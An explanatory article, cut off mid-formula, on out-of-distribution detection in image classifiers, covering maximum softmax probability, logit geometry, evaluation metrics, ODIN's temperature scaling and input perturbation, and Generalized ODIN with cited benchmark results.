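# Softmax confidence and logit-based scores for out-of-distribution detection

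## What is an out-of-distribution input, and what can a classifier's output say about it?

An image classifier is trained on labelled examples to assign each image to the best match from a fixed list of K classes. The list has no entry for "none of these", so a classifier for cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as a cat or a dog. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of spotting images that belong to none of the classes, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which a user uploads a selfie.

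Most machine learning relies on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same probability distribution as its training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID), or familiar, and inputs from some other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set out standard tests for predicting whether a new input to a trained classifier is OOD. It also posed the related problem of predicting whether the classifier's answer to a familiar input is wrong.

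### From an image to a list of probabilities

The detectors that concern us here use the last few sets of numbers that a neural network computes. A network passes an image through many layers, and the second-to-last stage produces a feature vector **a**, the penultimate activations. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, this vector has 2,048 entries. The last linear layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class:

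z = W**a** + b

The result z holds one number per class. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative, and they have no fixed scale. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. The classifier predicts that class.

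Take a classifier with three classes and three inputs, A, B and C:

| Input | Logits | Softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2, 1) | (0.9995, 0.0003, 0.0001) |
| B | (5, −3, −4) | (0.9995, 0.0003, 0.0001) |
| C | (10, 9.5, 1) | (0.62, 0.38, 0.0001) |

For A, the exponentials are about 22,026, 7.4 and 2.7, and the first makes up 99.95% of their sum. Each of B's logits is 5 lower than A's, which divides every exponential by e⁵, or about 148. This factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax, so B has the same probabilities as A. C has the same top logit as A, but its second logit is only 0.5 lower, so its top probability is 0.62.

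Any score that uses only the probabilities therefore gives A and B the same value, even though their logits are quite different. Experiments are needed to determine whether that difference is related to familiarity.

### New classes and new conditions

An input can differ from the training data because it belongs to a class that was not in training, which researchers call semantic shift, or because a known class appears in unusual conditions, which they call covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, describes semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, because new classes appear, and covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the classes stay the same, for instance through different lighting, style or image quality.

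Most work on OOD detection aims to detect only new classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark for these methods, that a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog, and a good classifier should label it as one. On this view, a detector that rejects the picture has made a mistake. The benchmark tests for this with "full-spectrum detection", which adds images of known classes under changed conditions to the inputs a detector should accept.

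Yang and colleagues mention, as exceptions, medical image classifiers, which may need to refuse anything that deviates from their training data, and game-playing systems that their designers never meant to transfer to another environment. Some research also tries to detect changed conditions themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests its method on detecting both new classes and ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. Rejecting a blurry photograph of a dog may therefore count as a success in one paper and an error in another.

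In practice, the two shifts can also occur together. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same corruptions to familiar and unfamiliar test images, because a change in the weather affects everything a camera records.

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work, so they also propose one. They treat data as pairs of an input and its label. A second distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any share below 100%, some region of pairs contains more than that share of the second distribution and has zero probability under the training distribution. Pictures of cars, labelled "car", meet this condition for a dataset of animals. Because the definition includes the label, a new class qualifies no matter how closely its members resemble a known one, although a detector receives only the image. Read literally, the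 definition would also cover a dog under a kind of blur that never occurs in training, but Zhang and colleagues count that input as familiar. Most experiments use a simpler rule, under which an input is OOD if its true class is not one of the K classes.

Researchers in several neighbouring fields study much the same problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes open-set recognition as training on some of a dataset's classes and testing on all of them. Novelty detection is the extreme case, with a single known class. OOD experiments usually take the unfamiliar images from a different dataset, which makes it easy to vary how much they differ from the training images.

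### Near and far

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the known classes, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from them. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark with both kinds for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects, such as bottles and apples. The far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenes, and differ from the training images in their low-level statistics as well as in their meaning.

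This grouping by content does not work for ImageNet-1K, the larger collection on which most recent work relies, because its 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which new classes are close to them. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the unfamiliar datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far group contains the species photographs of iNaturalist, along with Textures and OpenImage-O. On ImageNet, then, "near" partly means "hard", so detectors are expected to do worse on the near group, though the size of the gap is still informative.

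In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) add an "extreme" group of handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a synthetic group for testing specific weaknesses such as sensor failures.

### Accepting, rejecting and keeping count

A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ:

accept x if S(x) ≥ λ, and reject it otherwise

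A higher score means a more familiar input. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, define the score in the opposite direction, so a formula from one paper may need a minus sign to fit this rule. Raising the threshold λ rejects more of the unfamiliar inputs, but also more of the familiar ones. Choosing λ is also difficult without examples of the inputs that might appear, and researchers mostly compare scores using measures that either don't require a threshold or set it by convention.

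Accuracy would be a poor measure because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, a detector can reach high accuracy by always guessing the larger group when one group is much larger than the other. They instead used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A score unrelated to whether an input is ID or OOD has an AUROC of 50%, and a score that separates the two perfectly has an AUROC of 100%.

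The second common measure, FPR95, uses a single threshold. It is the probability that an unfamiliar input passes as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) define it this way in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the ODIN score.

Suppose a detector gives four familiar inputs the scores 9, 8, 7 and 4, and four unfamiliar inputs the scores 6, 5, 3 and 2.

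- **AUROC.** There are 16 ways to pair a familiar input with an unfamiliar one. The familiar inputs at 9, 8 and 7 beat all four unfamiliar ones, which makes 12 wins. The familiar input at 4 beats only those at 3 and 2. That gives 14 wins out of 16, or 87.5%.
- **FPR95.** With only four familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all four, so the threshold has to come down to 4. The unfamiliar inputs at 6 and 5 then get through, and the FPR95 is 50%.

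Without the single low-scoring familiar input, the AUROC would be 100% and the FPR95 would be zero. In a real test with thousands of images, the threshold is the score that 95% of the familiar images reach, so FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring familiar images.

FPR95 also depends on which group an author calls "positive". Liang and colleagues use the term for familiar inputs, while Zhang and colleagues use it for unfamiliar ones. Under the second convention, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, the threshold would have to rise above 6 to catch all four unfamiliar inputs, and the detector would then reject one familiar input in four, for an FPR95 of 25% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

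### The appeal of post-hoc scores, and a limit

One alternative is to add a "none of the above" class and train the network on examples of it. Liang and colleagues argue that there are infinitely many possible unfamiliar images, which makes such training demanding and ultimately intractable. Lee and colleagues add that the training examples may not match the inputs the system later receives, and that the extra training can reduce accuracy on the known classes.

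Post-hoc scores avoid this by working on a classifier that someone has already trained, without changing its weights. A company can add one to a system already in production, where retraining might cost too much. The classifier's labels also stay as they were: if the detector accepts an image, the system simply uses the original prediction. (A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs does still withhold an answer from one in twenty of them.)

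The simplest of these scores take almost no extra computation, because the network already produces the logits. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports running times for four image networks from what it calls a naive benchmark. Computing the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class, added at most 1% to the time of an ordinary pass through the network. The energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, added at most 5%. A method based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, added between 18% and 112%. ODIN takes more computation than MSP or the energy score because it computes a gradient, alters the image slightly and runs the network again.

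Another advantage of post-hoc scores is that they can be set up without any unfamiliar examples. This is true of MSP and the energy score in their basic forms, but less so of the methods that edit activations first. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) observe in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers typically tune the settings of those methods on a dataset of outliers.

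All of these scores depend on what the classifier learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is a fundamental problem. Training on cats and dogs rewards features that separate the two animals, not features that would distinguish an airplane from both. An airplane that shares some of the distinguishing features of one animal may therefore get a confident label. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The penultimate activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely above chance. Logits are a function of the penultimate activations, so no score based on logits can separate two inputs whose activations are the same.

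Their other objection is that a low probability does not show that an input is out of distribution. Softmax probabilities describe how the classifier divides its answer among the known classes, not whether the input belongs to any of them. Input C's top probability of 0.62 could come from a blurred photograph of a known animal that is hard to tell from another, or from an animal the network was never trained on.

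This argument shows that some errors are unavoidable, but not how common they are. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that unfamiliar inputs tend to receive lower top probabilities than familiar inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Li and colleagues themselves describe maximum softmax probability (MSP) as still highly competitive on benchmarks.

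## How much does the largest softmax probability reveal?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the simplest score in this family. It is at most 1, and its minimum is 1/K, which occurs when the classifier gives all K classes equal probability.

Researchers had tried thresholding the maximum softmax probability (MSP) before this became a standard method. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that thresholding helped a network reject unknown objects "somewhat" but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", meaningless pictures that a network labels with high confidence. A year later, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on vision, text and speech, and proposed it as the baseline that any new detector should beat.

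The largest softmax probability seemed unlikely to reveal much about whether an input was familiar. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a small increase in one logit can shift a lot of probability to its class. As a result, a classifier rarely gives all classes similar probabilities, even when the input is nonsense. The largest probability proved a poor measure of confidence when taken at face value, but it was still usually higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

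### The 2016 experiments

In each experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on one dataset and compared its top probabilities on that dataset's test set with those on inputs from elsewhere. These are some of their results:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean top probability on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 72% | 95% |
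| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 56% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Typeface letters | 92% | 85% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| Newswire, tagged by part of speech | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire, tagged by part of speech | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
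| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

The weakest result, 61%, is for weblogs, which are closer in style to newswire than tweets are. The tagger also labels one word at a time, so the detector must judge whether each word is unfamiliar in its context, and many words in a blog post would look normal in a newspaper. Similarity may also explain the 75% for newsgroups, where all the posts come from the same collection and only the topics differ. But holding out topics does not always make detection hard. The same procedure gave AUROCs of 92% and 95% on two collections of Reuters news stories.

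The speech experiments suggest that MSP's performance also depends on whether the unfamiliar input confuses the classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise, such as traffic or restaurant chatter, to recordings for a recurrent network that transcribes speech sounds. The noise more than doubled the network's errors, and MSP separated noisy from clean recordings with AUROCs of 98% to 100%. They also tested a different kind of network that copes well with noise, with an error rate of 29.7% on the ordinary test set and 30.4% on distorted speech. For the same kinds of noise, MSP's AUROCs on this network ranged from 68% to 94%. The two networks differ in other ways too, so the lower AUROCs may have other causes. Still, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an extra module to recognise distorted sound, and it reached at least 95% on every type of noise, so the second network's input contained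 evidence of the noise that MSP missed.

### A misleading number and a useful ranking

The digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, yet the top probability still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%. Both can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If most real digits score very close to 1, noise can average 0.91 and still rank below them.

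The same score can also mean different things for different classifiers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured average top probabilities for several networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% on its own test images and 76% on CIFAR-100 images. Their CIFAR-100 network averaged 75% on its own test images and 56% on CIFAR-10 images. A top probability of about 75% is therefore ordinary for an unfamiliar image in the CIFAR-10 network and for a familiar image in the CIFAR-100 network, so a threshold chosen for one would not suit the other. The well-known 91% figure for noise also depends on the network and the type of noise, since a convolutional digit classifier in the same study averaged only 46% on smoothed noise.

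A score that ranks inputs well can still filter them poorly. When Hein and colleagues used MSP to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 86%, but the FPR95 was 72%.

### Why the score carries any signal

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for giving a high probability to the correct class. It includes no unfamiliar inputs, so it isn't obvious why the classifier should be less confident about them. It helps to rewrite MSP in terms of the gaps between the largest logit and the others:

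MSP = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−(z_max − zⱼ)))

The sum runs over every class except the top one. Wide gaps between the top logit and the others make its terms tiny and push MSP towards 1. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used a model trained on images and captions to compare familiar images, from 100 ImageNet classes, with species photographs from iNaturalist, and found that the gaps were generally wider for the familiar images.

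Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, trace this difference to two properties of trained networks. The first is how the last layer arranges the classes. Each class i has a weight vector **w**ᵢ, one row of the matrix W, and apart from a small constant its logit is

zᵢ = ‖**w**ᵢ‖ ‖**a**‖ cos θᵢ

where ‖**a**‖ is the length of the penultimate activation vector and θᵢ is the angle between **a** and **w**ᵢ. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pearce and colleagues proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, training works best when the weight vectors have equal lengths and point as far away from one another as possible, with the images of each class in a tight cluster along its own vector. The networks they measured came fairly close to this, although related classes such as dog breeds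 had somewhat similar vectors. The arrangement leaves a large region near the boundaries between classes, where the top probability is low and an unfamiliar input can land.

They tested this by fixing the last layer's weights in various arrangements and training the rest of the network on three kinds of digit. Every version classified digits with about 99.5% accuracy, but only the evenly spaced arrangement and the one the network learned itself gave high AUROCs for telling digits from pictures of clothing. Good class boundaries are therefore not enough for novelty detection.

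The second property is that the network acts as a filter. Its later layers respond to features that help to tell the known classes apart, and an unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of them. This makes the activation vector shorter. The features that do appear are often in unusual combinations, so the vector also points less directly towards any one class. If the classes are perfectly spaced, the weight vectors have length 1 and the input is equally far from all the classes except the nearest, both effects fit into one formula:

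MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖**a**‖ (cos θ + 1/(K − 1))))

Here θ is the angle to the nearest class. If there are ten classes, the activation vector has length 10 and cos θ is 0.9, MSP is 0.9996. Halving the length reduces MSP to 0.95, and halving the cosine as well reduces it to 0.65. Real networks only roughly satisfy these assumptions, and Pearce and colleagues offer the formula as a mental model.

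In one experiment, a network trained on black-and-white digits, 9 pixels by 9, classified about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence were noisy, but they all contained features that resembled digits.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that across eight image and text datasets, a network's predictions drifted towards the best constant answer as inputs moved further from the training data. This is the best answer the network could give without using the input. For a classifier, it means giving each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so the top probability is usually low. In the networks they examined, activations shrank in the later layers, and the output came to depend mostly on constants within the network, which alone produced something close to the best constant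 answer.

Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a number along with a margin of uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became less familiar, which suggests that small activations don't simply lead to small outputs.

These results support the filtering explanation, but Kang and colleagues mainly studied known classes under changed conditions, such as corrupted photographs and sketches of familiar objects. The same shrinking that lowers the score of a new animal can therefore also lower the score of a sketch of a known one, causing false alarms in a system that should reject only new classes.

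### When the explanation fails

The filter works only if unfamiliar inputs lack the features the network has learned. Kang and colleagues found an exception in a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Adding speckled noise to the photographs made the network's activations larger and its age estimates higher, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Digits altered to fool a classifier also produced larger activations than ordinary digits.

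Filtering also has a drawback. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that the small weights a network learns suppress information that would help distinguish known classes from unknown ones. In the extreme case, the activations of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, as with the cats and dogs discussed earlier.

Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much of MSP's error comes from this overlap. They trained a network on each of five small-image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. MSP had an average AUROC of 87.7%. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, reached 88.4%, and a statistical model of where the training activations lie reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gap between entropy and the statistical model to the softmax layer, which can be highly confident about activations unlike any in training and also gives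 low confidence to familiar inputs that are ambiguous. They attribute the 7.4 points between the statistical model and a perfect score to overlapping activations, and conclude that overlap is the larger problem.

The averages make that conclusion look more secure than it is. Any flaw in their statistical model counts as overlap, so 7.4 points may be too high. The main source of error also differs between datasets. The softmax layer accounted for most of the error in the networks trained on digits and on clothing (for clothing, 9.7 points against 1.5 from overlap), while overlap accounted for most of it in the other three, especially CIFAR-100. When Pearce and colleagues instead fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, nearly all the error disappeared and MSP averaged 99.0%. However, the five tasks in that test, which included satellite images, pets and flowers, had little in common. Pearce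 and colleagues caution that softmax confidence may work less well when the unfamiliar inputs come from the same dataset or a related one.

Harder tests give worse results. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and a classifier can reasonably divide its probability among them. When Li and colleagues used such photographs as the familiar images, scores such as MSP separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. ImageNet classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about familiar photographs. Across 14 models, MSP and similar scores had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

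Hein and colleagues proved that networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero, become arbitrarily confident about almost any input if it is scaled up far enough. Ordinary images cannot be scaled this way because their brightness has a fixed range, but they also found noise images within that range that receive high confidence. By adjusting the noise to raise a CIFAR-10 network's confidence, they pushed its average top probability on these images to 100%. The AUROC fell to 3.5%, meaning the network was almost always more confident about the altered noise than about real photographs.

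### The baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use MSP as the standard comparison, including for problems very different from those of 2016. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) includes it as a baseline for models that make predictions from tabular data, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares every other method with it in a study of plant diseases.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is no longer the best score for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 81.6% for MSP, 84.3% for the largest logit, and 87.2% for ReAct, which clips unusually large activations. On the near-OOD set SSB-hard, however, MSP and ReAct differ by less than one point.

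MSP needs no training data and transfers fairly well between types of network. *CORE* (2026) found that scores based on logits, MSP among them, gave the most consistent results across architectures. However, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) found that the standard detectors do worse when all the training images come from a single domain, such as medical scans. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple probability scores were best at catching a classifier's mistakes on familiar classes, while other kinds of score were better at detecting new classes.

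## What do temperature scaling and input perturbation add?

MSP depends mostly on the gap between the highest logit and the next-highest ones, because exponentiation makes the contribution of much lower logits almost zero. ODIN (out-of-distribution detector for neural networks) also uses the top softmax probability as its score, but first divides the logits by a large temperature, which gives the lower logits more influence, and alters the image slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence. Liang and colleagues found that the two changes together moved the scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images further apart.

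### The procedure

With temperature T, the softmax probability of class i for an image x is

pᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Setting T to 1 gives the ordinary softmax. ODIN then works as follows:

1. Run the network on x and divide the logits by T.
2. Take the logarithm of the top class's probability and compute its gradient with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the log probability changes as that value increases.
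3. Move every pixel value by the same small amount ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Run the network on the altered image x̃ and divide the new logits by T.
5. Use the largest of the resulting probabilities as the score.

In symbols, steps 3 and 5 are

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log p_top(x; T))

S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x̃; T)

The method uses the altered image only to compute the score and takes the label from the original. Step 3 reverses a well-known attack on neural networks, in which equally small changes lower the probability of the correct class until the network misclassifies the image.

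The extra backward and forward passes slow the detector down. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) reports 0.53 milliseconds per image for a plain CIFAR-10 classifier and 1.34 for ODIN, about two and a half times as long. ODIN also needs the model's gradients, so people who can see only the model's outputs cannot use it.

### The effect of a high temperature

Let Δⱼ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j. With a temperature, the earlier formula for MSP in terms of these gaps becomes

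p_top = 1 / Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/T)

When T is much larger than the gaps, each exponential is close to 1 − Δⱼ/T. The sum has K terms, and the top class's own gap is zero, so

p_top ≈ 1 / (K − (K − 1)U₁/T)

where U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the K − 1 others. K and T are the same for every image, so as T grows, ranking images by their top probability becomes the same as ranking them by U₁.

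Of the three inputs from earlier, A and B both have gaps of 8 and 9, which average 8.5, while C has gaps of 0.5 and 9, which average 4.75. At T = 1,000, the top probability is 0.3352 for A and B and 0.3344 for C. All three are barely above the minimum of one third, but only their order matters. No temperature separates A from B, because their gaps are equal and stay equal after division by T.

Temperature can, however, reverse the order of two inputs whose logit gaps are distributed differently. Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks gives a photograph of a dog the logits (10, 7, 0) and an unfamiliar image the logits (10, 4, 4). Ordinary softmax gives the dog photograph a top probability of 0.953 and the unfamiliar image 0.995, because the dog photograph's cat logit is close to its top logit. But the average gap below the top logit is 6.5 for the dog photograph and 6 for the unfamiliar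 image, and the dog photograph ranks higher at temperatures above about 12.

Liang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10. A dog's logit for "cat" was close to its logit for "dog", while its logits for vehicles were much lower. An image from outside the training classes also had one large logit, but the remaining ones were bunched together. The next term of the expansion captures this difference. At high but finite temperatures, the ranking follows

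U₁ − U₂/(2T)

where U₂ is the average squared gap. Familiar images tended to have a larger U₁, which raises their scores. Among images with the same U₁, they also tended to have a larger U₂, which lowers them. Raising T shrinks the second term and so removes a penalty that fell mainly on familiar images.

Once that term is negligible, raising the temperature further has little effect. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the gains levelled off above about T = 100, and Liang and colleagues proved that, without input perturbation, the detection error approaches a constant as T increases. The later LogitGap score is computed directly from the gaps between logits.

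Calibration also divides the logits by T, but for a different purpose. It sets T so that the classifier's probabilities match its accuracy, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In ODIN, the scores only have to rank in-distribution inputs above out-of-distribution ones, so the probabilities don't need to match accuracy. At T = 1,000, a ten-class network that is right 95% of the time will typically have a top probability only slightly above 10%.

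### The effect of the small step

If ε is small, the change in the log probability is approximately the step multiplied by the slope, added up over all the pixel values:

log p_top(x̃; T) ≈ log p_top(x; T) + ε ‖∇ₓ log p_top(x; T)‖₁

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Every entry counts positively because each pixel moves in whichever direction raises the log probability. For example, if two three-pixel images have the same score but gradients of (2, −1, 0.5) and (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), a step of 0.01 raises the first image's log probability by 0.035 and the second's by 0.007, so their scores now differ.

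Input perturbation helps only if familiar images have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images had larger gradients than most of the unfamiliar images they tested, even among images with similar softmax scores. They offer no deeper explanation. Too large a step made detection worse, probably because the linear approximation no longer held.

At a high temperature the two parts of ODIN combine neatly. The log probability is then approximately a constant plus a multiple of U₁, so the final ranking is close to a ranking by

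U₁(x) + ε ‖∇ₓ U₁(x)‖₁

The second term depends on how the network responds to changes in the image, which cannot be determined from the logits alone. ODIN could therefore give A and B different scores, but the difference would come from their gradients, not from A's higher logits.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, used the size of a gradient as the whole score. Their method, GradNorm, takes the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights instead of the pixels. On an ImageNet classifier, its average FPR95 was 54.7%, compared with 73.0% for ODIN. But when Zhang and colleagues tested GradNorm on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for near-OOD images was only 54.9%, so a large gradient is not a reliable sign in every network that an image is in-distribution.

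### The original results

Liang and colleagues trained two image networks, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their unfamiliar images came from TinyImageNet, two collections of scenes (LSUN and iSUN) and random noise. They either cut small patches from the larger pictures or shrank them to CIFAR's size of 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the FPR95 of MSP, then of ODIN.

| Network and training data | TinyImageNet, cropped | TinyImageNet, resized | LSUN, cropped | Gaussian noise |
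|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 34.7% → 4.3% | 40.8% → 7.5% | 39.3% → 8.7% | 12.3% → 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 38.9% → 23.4% | 45.6% → 25.5% | 35.0% → 21.8% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.8% → 17.3% | 82.2% → 44.3% | 69.4% → 17.6% | 95.4% → 0.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.6% → 43.9% | 79.2% → 55.9% | 74.0% → 39.6% | 99.2% → 1.0% |

The first result is the best known. The main text gives its settings as T = 1,000 and a step of 0.0012, but the appendix lists the step as 0.0014. The gains on Wide ResNet were smaller. With that network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN raised the AUROC for cropped TinyImageNet only from 92.9% to 94.2%, though it lowered the FPR95 by more than 15 points.

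Two of these results show that each part of ODIN can work alone. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and cropped LSUN, the best step size was zero, so temperature scaling alone reduced the FPR95 from 39.3% to 8.7%. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet and Gaussian noise, the best temperature was 1, so input perturbation alone reduced it from 95.4% to 0.2%.

However, most of these test images were easy to tell from the training data. Zhang and colleagues left the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN sets out of their benchmark because obvious artefacts make detection trivial. ODIN improved detection much less when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced the FPR95 for CIFAR-100 images from 57.1% to 47.2%. With the two datasets swapped, the FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. The improvement was also small when Liang and colleagues held out 20 of CIFAR-100's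 classes as the unfamiliar ones.

### Tuning on the unfamiliar images

The main objection to these results is that Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using images from the unfamiliar datasets they tested on. For each dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. They then tested ODIN on the remaining images. Someone deploying a classifier would not normally have a sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive, and MSP had no comparable settings to adjust.

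They replied that the choice of tuning data hardly matters. They tuned ODIN on one unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the others, and for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets gave identical results. Even random noise worked as a tuning set. The exception was cropped LSUN, for which the best step size was zero. Tuning on it roughly doubled the FPR95 on three other datasets, for example from 7.5% to 14.9% on resized TinyImageNet. That was still far below the 40.7% for MSP, so their claim is well supported for the datasets they used. It does not cover unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training classes, since none of the tuning sets consisted of such images.

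ODIN did less well in an independent test, though it still compared well with other methods. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) chose each method's settings and threshold using one unfamiliar dataset, then measured its accuracy on another, with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. They ran 308 experiments per method. A network trained directly to distinguish the familiar images from those in the tuning set was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third. ODIN was the best method for the larger and more varied images, yet its average accuracy stayed below 80%, where guessing would score 50%. ODIN is less able to overfit than a whole network because it has only a few numbers to tune.

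Tuning has become a more pressing problem as detectors have gained more settings. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of tuning set can change which of several recent detectors ranks best, though they did not test ODIN. They propose holding out some of the training classes, training extra networks on the rest, and choosing the settings that best reject the held-out classes. For one detector with three settings, this gave an AUROC of 86.2% for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, compared with 71.8% after tuning on Gaussian noise.

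### Generalized ODIN

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) wanted to avoid needing unfamiliar data for tuning. They first tried this with ordinary ODIN, fixing T at 1,000 and choosing the step size that most increased the average score of familiar validation images. They reasoned that a step size that raises familiar scores a lot should also separate them from unfamiliar ones.

On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, this version had a higher AUROC than MSP on all eight unfamiliar datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it had a lower one on five of the eight, including cropped TinyImageNet, where it reached 88.2% against 92.1% for MSP. The step size may partly explain the lower CIFAR-10 scores. The smallest value in their search was 0.0025, while Liang and colleagues chose 0.0014 for most datasets with their CIFAR-10 DenseNet and larger values for CIFAR-100.

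The larger change in Generalized ODIN is to let the network learn its own temperature for each image. Hsu and colleagues start from the fact that a classifier's probabilities take for granted that the input is familiar. By the rule for conditional probability,

p(class | familiar, x) = p(class and familiar | x) / p(familiar | x)

An unfamiliar image might have a probability of only 0.1 of being familiar, and 0.09 of being both familiar and a dog. Dividing the second number by the first gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, which doesn't show that both numbers were small.

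They therefore build each logit as a quotient:

zᵢ = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

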